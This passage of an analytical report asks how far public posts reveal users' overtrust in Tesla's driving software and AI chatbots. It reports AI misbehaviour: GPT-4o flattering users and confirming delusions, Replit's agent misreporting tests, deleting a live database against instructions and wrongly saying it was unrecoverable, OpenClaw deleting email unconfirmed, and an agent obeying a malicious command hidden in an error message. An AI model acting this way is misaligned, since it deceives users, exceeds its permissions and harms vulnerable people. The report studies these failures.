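NHTSA also demanded Tesla's assessment of how well consumers' expectations of FSD in poor visibility match what the system can do, along with all the research and data Tesla had used to evaluate consumers' understanding. In effect, the regulator asked for Tesla's estimate of $e - a$. Other requests covered which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is driving and which kinds of misuse it considered during development. If Tesla had mined owners' posts for misunderstandings, the results would appear to fall within the demand. This gives companies a reason not to look for misunderstandings, because looking creates records that a regulator can later request,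 but a company that never looked would have to tell NHTSA that it had no such research.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, but not for those about the 15 examples or consumers' understanding. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have published the answers. Tesla has often asked for confidentiality in these investigations, most recently in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), so NHTSA may already know what Tesla has learned about its customers' expectations while other developers and the drivers do not.

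## Chatbots: what users posted before companies acted

Chatbot failures are harder to reconstruct than Tesla's, because the dates come mostly from companies' accounts, reporters and the posts themselves rather than from a regulator's files. Chatbots can also agree with their users and so create the trust that an analyst is trying to measure.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost everything. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) describes a user who asked, in deliberately terrible spelling, what their IQ was. ChatGPT estimated 130 to 145.

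On 25 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a fix in reply to a post on X that called the model "yes-man like". That weekend, a user started the thread *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* on OpenAI's developer forum and listed six posts that had reached the top of Reddit in the previous 12 hours. One said that the model had begun treating its user as a prophet sent by God after fewer than six messages. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

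OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described what the company had known before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other people's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI later concluded that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

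OpenAI may have known more than this suggests. It wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and they report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Employees also told them that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day.

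It is unclear how much the public posts contributed to the rollback. OpenAI says it spent two days monitoring usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", which could mean Reddit threads, thumbs-down ratings or both. Altman's reply shows only that he was reading complaints on the first day. The update had passed an A/B test of what users liked, but drew public complaints within hours. One likely reason is that people recognise flattery more easily when it is aimed at somebody else. Users in the A/B test rated praise of their own ideas, while thousands of people on Reddit saw a stranger being praised in a screenshot.

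An analyst could have detected this signal at the time, because many people described the same fault within hours of a dated release and anyone with an account could try to reproduce it. The posts gave OpenAI little early warning about the April update, though, since the company noticed the problem almost as soon as users did.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to act. eWeek described Reddit threads, some with thousands of upvotes, in which users complained about GPT-4o's relentless cheerfulness after an update on 27 March. Al-Sibai also mentions weeks of complaints in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable*, and Altman's own post on 27 April, quoted by BGR, blamed "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI nevertheless went back to the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too, but that OpenAI did not want to lose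 its gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore addressed only the weekend's complaints, not those from the previous month.

### Who believed the praise

Most people who posted about the flattery were making fun of it. The user who misspelled the question about IQ was testing ChatGPT, and so was the one who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Their posts showed that the model was faulty and that their own trust in it was fairly well calibrated.

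Some posts don't show whether the user believed the chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), a Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication and got a reply that began "I am so proud of you". He may have been testing the model, so the post is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer than that anyone was about to act on it.

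A flattering model is a product defect, while believing its praise is miscalibrated trust, and a small invented example shows how they combine. A user has a theory in physics and gives it a 10% chance of being right. She expects the chatbot to endorse a correct theory 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so each endorsement should multiply her odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If she asks three times and treats the answers as independent, then

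$$\text{odds after three endorsements} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4^3 \approx 7.1$$

and she is now about 88% sure. If the chatbot endorses every theory, however, the three endorsements carry no information and she should still be at 10%. She has made no mistake in the arithmetic. Her mistake is to expect the chatbot to reject wrong theories 80% of the time when it never does, so on that task $m = 0.8 - 0 = +0.8$. OpenAI could reduce $m$ by retraining the model, which raises $a$, or by persuading her to expect less, which lowers $e$.

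*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who updates beliefs perfectly. Even this user could become confident in a false belief. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because it could still select which facts to mention. A person who ends up with an outlandish belief is not necessarily gullible, and a warning to "check the facts" may not be enough.

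The developer-forum thread did contain some apparent believers, but they posted lower down and sounded contented. One person, who said they had set ChatGPT to find fellow prophets, pasted in its explanation of its "new upgrades", which supposedly let it recognise sincerity. Another linked to a ChatGPT session that had supposedly produced a fix for the first fault on the list, due to take effect in a couple of days. If these posters were serious, they thought that a chatbot could report reliably on its own updates and that a conversation could repair the model for everybody. Other users asked the first poster to stop spamming the thread. A filter for complaints would have kept the six angry headlines and probably discarded both replies.

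### Delusions that relatives reported

Around the time of the rollback, a 27-year-old teacher started a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". Klee (2025) interviewed her and several people with similar stories for *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*. Her partner had first used ChatGPT to organise his day. She said that within four or five weeks he believed he had made it self-aware, then that it was God, and then that he was God himself. A mechanic in Idaho, who had used ChatGPT to translate conversations with Spanish-speaking colleagues, came to believe he had brought it to life. His wife told Klee that she had to tread carefully in case he left her, which may help explain why she turned to strangers.

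OpenAI had been warned before the thread appeared. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that in the same month a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about her son's "delusional breakdown". *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists this among other reported cases and adds that the chatbot had told him to stop his prescribed medication and described his parents as dangerous.

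| 2025 | What the public could see | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Complaints about flattery begin after the update of 27 March | Strange, enthusiastic emails reach Altman |
| April | Users post screenshots of extreme praise | Testers have doubts; OpenAI launches the update, then withdraws it |
| By 4 May | Relatives describe delusions on Reddit and to Klee | |
| June | | The head of safety systems presents work on vulnerable users to staff |
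| August | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sue OpenAI | GPT-5, which pushes back more against delusional thinking, becomes the default |

The relatives' thread did not appear before the emails. It came about three months before GPT-5, but OpenAI was already working on the problem for part of that time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that reports of troubling conversations, online and in emails, helped the company understand the problem, along with the April episode and a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That study included a survey of more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this doesn't show that heavy use was the cause.

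OpenAI's investigators routinely looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for psychological distress. Some of its staff had seen a related problem years before with Replika, an app for creating AI companions that had used OpenAI's technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

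By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had been hospitalized and three had died. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* cites press reports linking delusional spirals to at least 14 deaths, and almost 300 cases gathered by the Human Line Project, a support group. The two collections of cases may overlap, and neither can show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November, it was encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions, searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and offering alerts to parents.

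Raine's death also shows a limit of public posts. In the weeks before he died, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. Someone who is hiding a crisis from their parents is unlikely to describe it on Reddit. After August, many users put the opposite pressure on OpenAI by posting that they missed the warmer GPT-4o. If OpenAI had followed the volume of complaints, it would have removed the flattery in April and brought it back in the autumn.

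Better information would not correct every delusion about a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change when the evidence conflicts with it. The teacher eventually convinced her partner that the update had been faulty, and he became less extreme after switching to an older model. The mechanic's wife had argued with him for days without success. An analyst reading the two stories in early May could not have known which man needed a doctor rather than an explanation.

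### What witnesses see and what they miss

People with delusions post about their beliefs but don't describe them as delusions. A man in the Midwest told Klee that warning signs about his estranged wife were "all over Facebook", where she was becoming a spiritual adviser with ChatGPT's help. A classifier might have labeled her posts as those of an enthusiastic customer. Her husband could compare them with her earlier behavior, but he was not a neutral witness because he was divorcing her.

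*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 reports from people describing their own experience with 90 describing someone else's, usually a relative's or partner's. The 185 reports were sent to the Human Line Project through a web form rather than posted publicly, but their writers, like people who post publicly, had chosen to come forward. Pairs of clinically trained raters coded what each report mentioned.

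| Feature of the report | Users about themselves | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight (not recognising that a belief may be a symptom) | 22% | 60% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Use for companionship | 32% | 8% |
| Compulsive use | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

The form exaggerates some of these differences because it asked witnesses directly whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said that the AI was conscious or alive. It did not ask witnesses about loss of insight, so that difference is harder to attribute to the form, although Morrin and colleagues note that witnesses may have reported more severe cases. Users knew much more about why they had turned to the chatbot and what it had said. Developers need accounts from both groups, because a witness can often see that someone believes too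 much but not which answers persuaded them.

Some people can recognize their overtrust only once it is over. Eight of the 95 users described a recovery, while no witness did. For example, a member of a peer-support group told Michigan Public (2026) about the time he thought he was "communicating with a digital god". Such accounts help explain how the belief grew, but they come too late to warn anyone about the person who held it.

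Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that the timing fits both the flattering update and ChatGPT's new memory of earlier chats, but that growing use could also explain it. Publicity is another possible explanation, since the form opened in August 2025, after months of press coverage, when people were more likely to connect a recent crisis with a chatbot. The researchers call their results preliminary signal detection, and the data can't support a much stronger claim.

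Forum moderators can see the same delusion in many strangers at once, which relatives cannot. In 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit forum that favours faster AI progress, said they had quietly banned over 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. In a comment reprinted by Church Times, one moderator guessed that at least tens of thousands were affected, but bans on one forum are not enough to estimate that number. The rise was worth investigating, but this kind of moderation can remove the evidence, so an analyst who collected the forum's posts later might find less of a problem than the moderators had seen.

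### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, built an application with Replit's coding agent and posted about it on X as he went. About a week in, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. He then complained that the agent was inventing data and misreporting test results, but he kept using it. Soon afterwards, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission.

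The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Within days Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. Replit does not appear to have published the results of its own tests from before the deletion.

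This case clearly involved both a defect and misplaced trust. An agent that can wipe live data against instructions is faulty, and Masad treated it as such. Lemkin seems to have expected the agent to be unable to break an instruction typed into a chat. He had publicly described the agent as unreliable before the deletion, so his trust may already have been falling while he continued to rely on it. An analyst who scored only the sentiment of his posts would have concluded that the risk was falling just before the agent deleted the data.

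The enthusiastic post looks ominous only in hindsight. Many people were delighted with coding agents that summer, and presumably most of them didn't lose their databases. The complaint about invented data was a better warning sign because it described a specific failure in a project that was still running. But Replit didn't need either post to know that its agent could write to production databases, and separating the databases protects customers whatever they believe about the agent.

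### An agent in the inbox

The false belief about instructions appeared again in February 2026. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, had begun deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She explained that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, which made her overconfident. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process.

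Few users have explained their miscalibrated trust as completely as Yue, who gave her expectation, her reasons for it and the condition that made it wrong. Her estimate $e$ may have been accurate for the test inbox, but $a$ was lower for the real one and, despite her profession, she had not adjusted $e$.

The post came too late to serve as a warning about her own inbox, and Lemkin's posts had described much the same mistake seven months earlier with another company's product. Alerting developers to a type of mistake is a more realistic use of such posts than predicting one person's accident. After Lemkin's case, any developer of agents could have asked whether its own users mistook chat instructions for access controls, and tested whether those instructions stayed in effect throughout a long task.

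In one of the Reddit posts about agents that Rowe and colleagues collected, a coding agent hit an installation error and tried to fix it by running a command hidden in the error message. The command was malicious and gave an attacker access to the user's computer. The user was exposed because of a related assumption, that an agent takes orders only from its owner. The person whose home directory an agent had deleted no longer trusted the product and had started to worry about other people trusting it, writing that they couldn't imagine people using it in a business.

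### Similar posts that led to nothing

Case histories start from a disaster, so they leave out posts that sounded just as alarming but led to nothing. In July 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become stupider. Peter Welinder, then an OpenAI vice-president, replied on X that it had not, and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily. Those complaints looked much like the ones about flattery in March 2025. The main difference is that a screenshot of absurd praise is enough to show the fault, whereas checking a claim of decline requires a comparison with the older model.

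Mystical posts are even harder to judge. Klee describes an Instagram account with 72,000 followers on which a man asks an AI about a war in heaven, and viewers comment "We are remembering". On a forum for supposed clairvoyants, some comments claimed to come from sentient AIs. Klee reports no crisis arising from either. He also spoke to Sem, a 45-year-old who was puzzled because the same ChatGPT persona kept returning after he had deleted its memories. Sem knew that ChatGPT was not sentient by any established definition, but he wondered whether he was delusional. If he had posted this, readers could easily have mistaken it for a post from the first week of the teacher's story.

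The teacher's thread was stronger evidence because other people replied with similar accounts. But its title supplied a diagnosis, which may have encouraged readers to fit their own experiences to it. That would be stimulated reporting on a small scale. Klee's interviews and the chat messages one wife showed him made some of the accounts more credible than the number of replies could.

In April 2025, one user in the developer-forum thread warned that people would bond with the flattering model and become deeply depressed when OpenAI took it away. Many people later said this had happened to them when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August. Another user in the thread was sure that OpenAI would fix the problem immediately, and a third had noticed no change except that the model was chattier. In April, readers could not have told from the posts alone which of the three to believe.

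## Do public posts match what users believe and do?

A post contains only what its writer chose to make public. Researchers can also learn what people believe and do by interviewing them, recording them driving, setting them a task, or analysing their private conversations with a chatbot. None of the studies below compared a person's posts with the same person's private behaviour, so they can check posts only indirectly. They do suggest which kinds of overtrust people write about and which they keep quiet about or never notice.

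### Interviews with forum members

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, of Delft University of Technology, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers over Zoom between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. All the drivers had Autopilot, and 82% also had FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving.

In closed questions, 90% of drivers said Autopilot was a hands-on feature, but 17% thought it made driving autonomous and 75% agreed there were no safety issues with it. While 93% trusted Autopilot and nobody reported distrusting it, 42% trusted FSD Beta and 36% said they did not. Drivers distinguished between two systems in the same car, so an analyst who counted posts about "trust in Tesla" would miss this difference.

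A correct answer to a closed question didn't always reflect what a driver believed or did. One driver agreed that Autopilot was hands-on, then added that it could probably be hands-off on the interstate, because its mistakes there were slow enough for a driver to grab the wheel in time. This driver touched the wheel only "to appease the system". Another said Autopilot was really nice to have if you came home very late at night and dozed off. On a forum, that remark would look like a satisfied customer's recommendation, but an interviewer can ask how often the driver dozes off.

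People will evidently admit to serious misuse when someone asks. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, studied this part of the interviews. The misuse included driving hands-free, moving the wheel to fake attention and sleeping while the system was on, according to a later paper from the same project, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*

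However, the researchers looked for drivers in the places where owners post, so the interviews are not an independent check on posts. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through Reddit, YouTube, Discord and the Tesla Motors Club forum, among others, and participants then suggested other people. The resulting group was 91% male and 30% engineers, and had used Autopilot for more than two years on average. If forum members understand their cars better than other owners do, both their posts and their interviews will make owners in general look better informed than they are. There is some sign of this difference in Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, who contrast their participants with those in a 2023 study by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, where users did not accurately understand the limits of partial automation.

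The interviews are more useful for working out what a post might mean. Nordhoff and De Winter found that some drivers switched the automation off because they enjoyed driving, and others because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users. Neither reason implies a false belief about what the system can do, so a post such as "I never use it in town" can look like undertrust when it isn't.

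A search for "trust" would also probably miss many drivers who describe their doubts as nerves or stress. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker counted how often words for trust and safety appeared in the transcripts near words for possible causes, such as software updates. Words for feeling unsafe appeared in these pairings 1,531 times and words for low trust only 69 times, even though more than a third of the drivers distrusted FSD Beta. Part of the gap arises because the list of words for feeling unsafe was much longer than the list for trust.

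### A month behind the wheel

People can tell an interviewer only about habits they are aware of. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers instead give people a car and record how they use it on ordinary trips. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran two such studies with MIT's AgeLab and describes them in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

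In the first study, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, which steers within the lane but requires the driver's hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two of the groups were more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group changed little, but was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on.

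The second study followed 14 people, none of whom had used partial automation before, as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while warnings that escalated because the driver did not respond in time fell by 64%.

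Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, found that the drivers were answering the reminders faster but spending more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could be inattentive before the car reacted. An analyst who saw only the fall in escalations would wrongly think the drivers had become more attentive. In week four, such a driver could truthfully post "I never get the loud alarm any more", and readers might well take it as a sign of careful driving.

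Complaints about the warnings would be just as ambiguous. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who posted about false alarms could be right about the sensor and still be spending too much time on the phone.

Neither study measured beliefs. Drivers who look away more as the weeks pass may expect more of the car, or may just be bored. The Tesla sample was also small. It had 14 drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, in which Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and could not be used again for the rest of the trip. If that driver had also been the only one who posted often, the group's public posts would have mostly described one unusual person and shown little about the other 13.

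The studies add evidence of gradual change, which posts are unlikely to contain. Most drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could reconstruct had braked late or not at all. A crash is an event that a driver can report, but a driver who looks away for slightly longer each week has no particular event to post about.

### What drivers can learn from forums

Some owners notice a car's limits and explain them to others on forums. In the study by Mamun and Mueller, advice from such exchanges about FSD helped people anticipate hazards and, in two laboratory experiments, recognise dangerous conditions. The researchers suggest that forums may offer some of the best training available, because the company that sells the system has an interest in hiding its limitations and doesn't control what owners write.

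The experiments show that the posts contained useful knowledge, but not that the people who wrote them had miscalibrated trust. An owner who can describe exactly where the car fails probably expects it to fail there, so good warnings may come mostly from drivers whose trust is about right.

If reading these warnings also improves calibration outside the laboratory, forums may understate confusion. Regular readers would learn from them, while owners who never visit would keep making the same mistakes without posting about them. This is uncertain because Mamun and Mueller chose what their participants saw, and a new owner on a real forum may skip the warnings and watch videos of perfect drives.

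### Errors that nobody noticed

The main gap in public posts is errors that users never notice. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) recorded many such errors in *Vibe Visualizing*, a study in which 20 people with no training or professional experience in making charts used ChatGPT to make them. Each person completed three tasks, without a time limit, using data about films or cars. One task, for example, was to show an investor which film genres perform better. Three of the researchers then examined the conversations and more than 170 charts.

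The charts averaged roughly two design flaws each. Common ones were missing units and shortened axes, which can make small differences look large. In 12 of the 60 sessions, participants wrote down factually wrong conclusions, mostly because a badly designed chart had misled them. Yet they rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

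One participant, whose charts averaged 2.4 flaws, called the output "very understandable, clear and easy to understand". Another tried to make a chart easier to read and said the change "completely wrecked the entire chart". A filter for harm would keep only a post from the second person, who had at least noticed a problem.

Lee and colleagues also gave the participants' opening prompts to Claude and Gemini. Claude sometimes described a "strong downward slope" when the chart on the screen was empty. Anyone would notice that error, and a screenshot of it would be popular. Another of Claude's answers put the number of films analysed at 719 when the dataset had only 709, and hardly anyone would check that figure.

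People who don't know what a good chart looks like can't complain that theirs is bad, and the same applies to someone who asks a chatbot about tax law or medicine because they don't know the subject. This problem doesn't depend on how common the design flaws were. Not every flaw is dangerous, and the 20 volunteers had little reason to be careful because they had no money at stake.

Users can also miss manipulation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply. Participants readily objected to blatant cases, such as a chatbot that posed as an authority, but often overlooked flattery or thought it normal for a chatbot. They were especially likely to miss subtle tactics if they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement. Ordinary users probably miss more, because they have no neutral reply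 to compare with the flattering one and no researcher asking what they think of it.

A survey can at least count the people who noticed no errors. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 19% said they had never received an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Some may have asked only easy questions, and others probably believed the errors, but we can't tell these groups apart from their answers. More than 95% of those surveyed were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked.

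The same paper describes an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer, in most cases with sources or a statement of the chatbot's confidence. These additions slightly influenced what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. A post written after a user finds an error may therefore be poor evidence of how much the user trusted the answer beforehand.

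### What companies find in private conversations

AI companies can analyse users' conversations directly instead of relying on public posts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one category.

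Even 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users would be about 560,000 people, based on the figure of more than 800 million users cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The 0.07% estimate is uncertain because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a system that catches a useful share of such rare cases will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged just three in every 10,000 users without these symptoms, those users would account for 0.03 of the 0.07 percentage points.

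None of the three figures measures miscalibrated trust, since neither distress nor attachment requires a false belief about what ChatGPT can do.

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, came closer to measuring it. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. A small Claude model first discarded conversations of little relevance. A larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" and described the behaviour in them. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

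About 1,140 of the conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About 720 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's. This test is lenient on a four-step scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

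For anyone who mines posts, the users' reactions are more worrying than the percentages. Most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, and they wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the ones with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. If these users posted in public, they would probably write very positive reviews.

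Other users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and many regretted it immediately. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". These users have something to complain about, so their problem could appear more common in posts than the false beliefs do. In the logs it was rarer, at 0.018% of conversations, although the researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it.

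Ratings within a chatbot have some of the same weaknesses as public posts. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were potentially harmful grew between late 2024 and late 2025. But users choose whether to rate a conversation, and the researchers note that the kind of people who do may have changed.

### What logs and posts each miss

A company's chat logs don't record what users do after a conversation ends. A user may follow bad advice, lose money a month later and never mention it to the chatbot. Even within the logs, a false belief can be hard to find if it grows over many separate chats. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing one conversation at a time.

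| What happens | What the chatbot company's logs contain | What may appear in public posts |
|---|---|---|
| A user believes a wrong answer and never finds out | The wrong answer, perhaps followed by thanks | Nothing, or praise |
| A user acts on a wrong answer and suffers for it later | The answer, but usually not the consequence | An account of both |
| A user's delusion alarms a partner | The user's messages | The partner's account, often without the messages |
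| A person avoids a chatbot that would have helped | Nothing, because there is no conversation | Advice to others not to use it |

The last row matters for undertrust because someone who gave up on chatbots two years ago over arithmetic errors will not appear in this year's logs, but may still be warning people about them on a forum. But logs include millions of people who never post, and a company can randomly sample its logs to estimate how often something happens in conversations, which nobody can do from posts.

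### From all users to the few who post

An analyst can count a user's false belief only if the user encounters a situation that gives them something to write about, notices what happened, and describes it publicly. The post then has to stay online, and the analyst has to search the right site and understand the post. Some users are missed at every step, and some groups are missed at much higher rates than others. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are not typical of the population to begin with.

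Companies can also influence what users post. Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* reports that Tesla's agreement with early FSD testers encouraged them to share "responsibly and selectively" and to consider posting fewer videos. Rafael Santoni, a tester with his own YouTube channel, said 90% or more of his testing time went unpublished because publishing it would be too much work. Galileo Russell deleted his monorail video after a clip of his car turning towards pedestrians on a crossing went viral. He then promised to be "more selective".

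These testers had reasons to hide failures, but the owners who uploaded their close calls in 2015 had reasons to show them. So an analyst can't assume that posts always exaggerate a problem or always understate it.

The invented example below compares two groups of drivers who overtrust the same system equally. The enthusiasts follow every software release and talk about it online, while the commuters just want to get to work.

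| Step, over one month | Enthusiasts | Commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the group | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Overtrust the system | 20%, or 20,000 | 20%, or 20,000 |
| Meet a situation that it cannot handle | 10%, or 2,000 | 10%, or 2,000 |
| Notice the failure | 60%, or 1,200 | 20%, or 400 |
| Post about it in public | 5%, or 60 | 0.5%, or 2 |
| Analyst finds and recognises the post | 50%, or 30 | 50%, or 1 |

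The analyst sees 30 posts from one group and one from the commuters, although overtrust is equally common in both. Even if every commuter overtrusted the system, they would produce only five posts.

Dividing by each group's total number of posts removes only part of the difference. If the enthusiasts write 10,000 posts a month about their cars and the commuters write 1,000, posts that reveal overtrust make up 0.3% of the enthusiasts' posts and 0.1% of the commuters'. The remaining threefold difference comes from the enthusiasts' greater ability to notice failures.

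Counts over time can mislead in the same way. If the enthusiasts come to trust the system more and so watch the road less, they may notice only 30% of its failures instead of 60%. The number of posts would then fall from 30 to 15 a month while the danger grew. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automation, told Vice that partly automated driving becomes most dangerous when people start trusting it.

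### Whether a belief exists and how common it is

Despite this selection, a post can still show that someone holds a belief. If one owner sincerely writes that the car always stops for stalled lorries, and tests of that software version show that it often does not, at least one owner overtrusts it. The post has to be specific enough to test, and the analyst needs good reason to think it is not a joke or an advertisement. Posts from several owners describing different trips are stronger evidence than posts from several owners repeating the same story.

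The evidence from public posts is stronger still when researchers find the same thing in people who did not post about it, as they have with inattention while using Autopilot. Owners filmed themselves letting go of the wheel, drivers described their inattention to interviewers, and IIHS and MIT recorded it in people who had never used such a system before. This evidence establishes the behaviour, although the belief behind it differs from driver to driver.

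Even a large number of posts cannot show how common a belief is. Thirty sincere posts by 30 different owners show that at least 30 people hold the belief, but they might be 30 out of 50 owners or 30 out of two million. Finding no posts doesn't show that nobody holds it, since the most mistaken people may not have noticed a problem to post about. To turn the number of posts into a rate, researchers would have to ask a random sample of users both what they believe and whether they have posted about it. But that survey would already show how common the belief was, so the posts would be useful mainly for deciding which belief to ask about.

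## Privacy, consent and access to posts

A company that uses posts only to decide which belief to ask about still has to collect and store what people wrote for other readers. In Europe, this makes the company legally responsible for those people's data. The strictest rules apply to some of the most useful posts, such as a wife's account of her husband's delusions.

### Why a public post is still personal data

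The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about a directly or indirectly identifiable person, even if that person has published it. A Reddit username hides the user's name, but it links years of posts that may mention a town, an employer and a car, and these details could identify the user indirectly.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which explain how the GDPR applies to the automated collection of web pages. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October. It wrote the guidelines for companies that train AI models, so they apply to safety monitoring only by analogy.

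The GDPR may change. In October, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate a final text, but a company planning a monitor now should assume that the law will still protect pseudonymous posts.

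### Finding a legal basis

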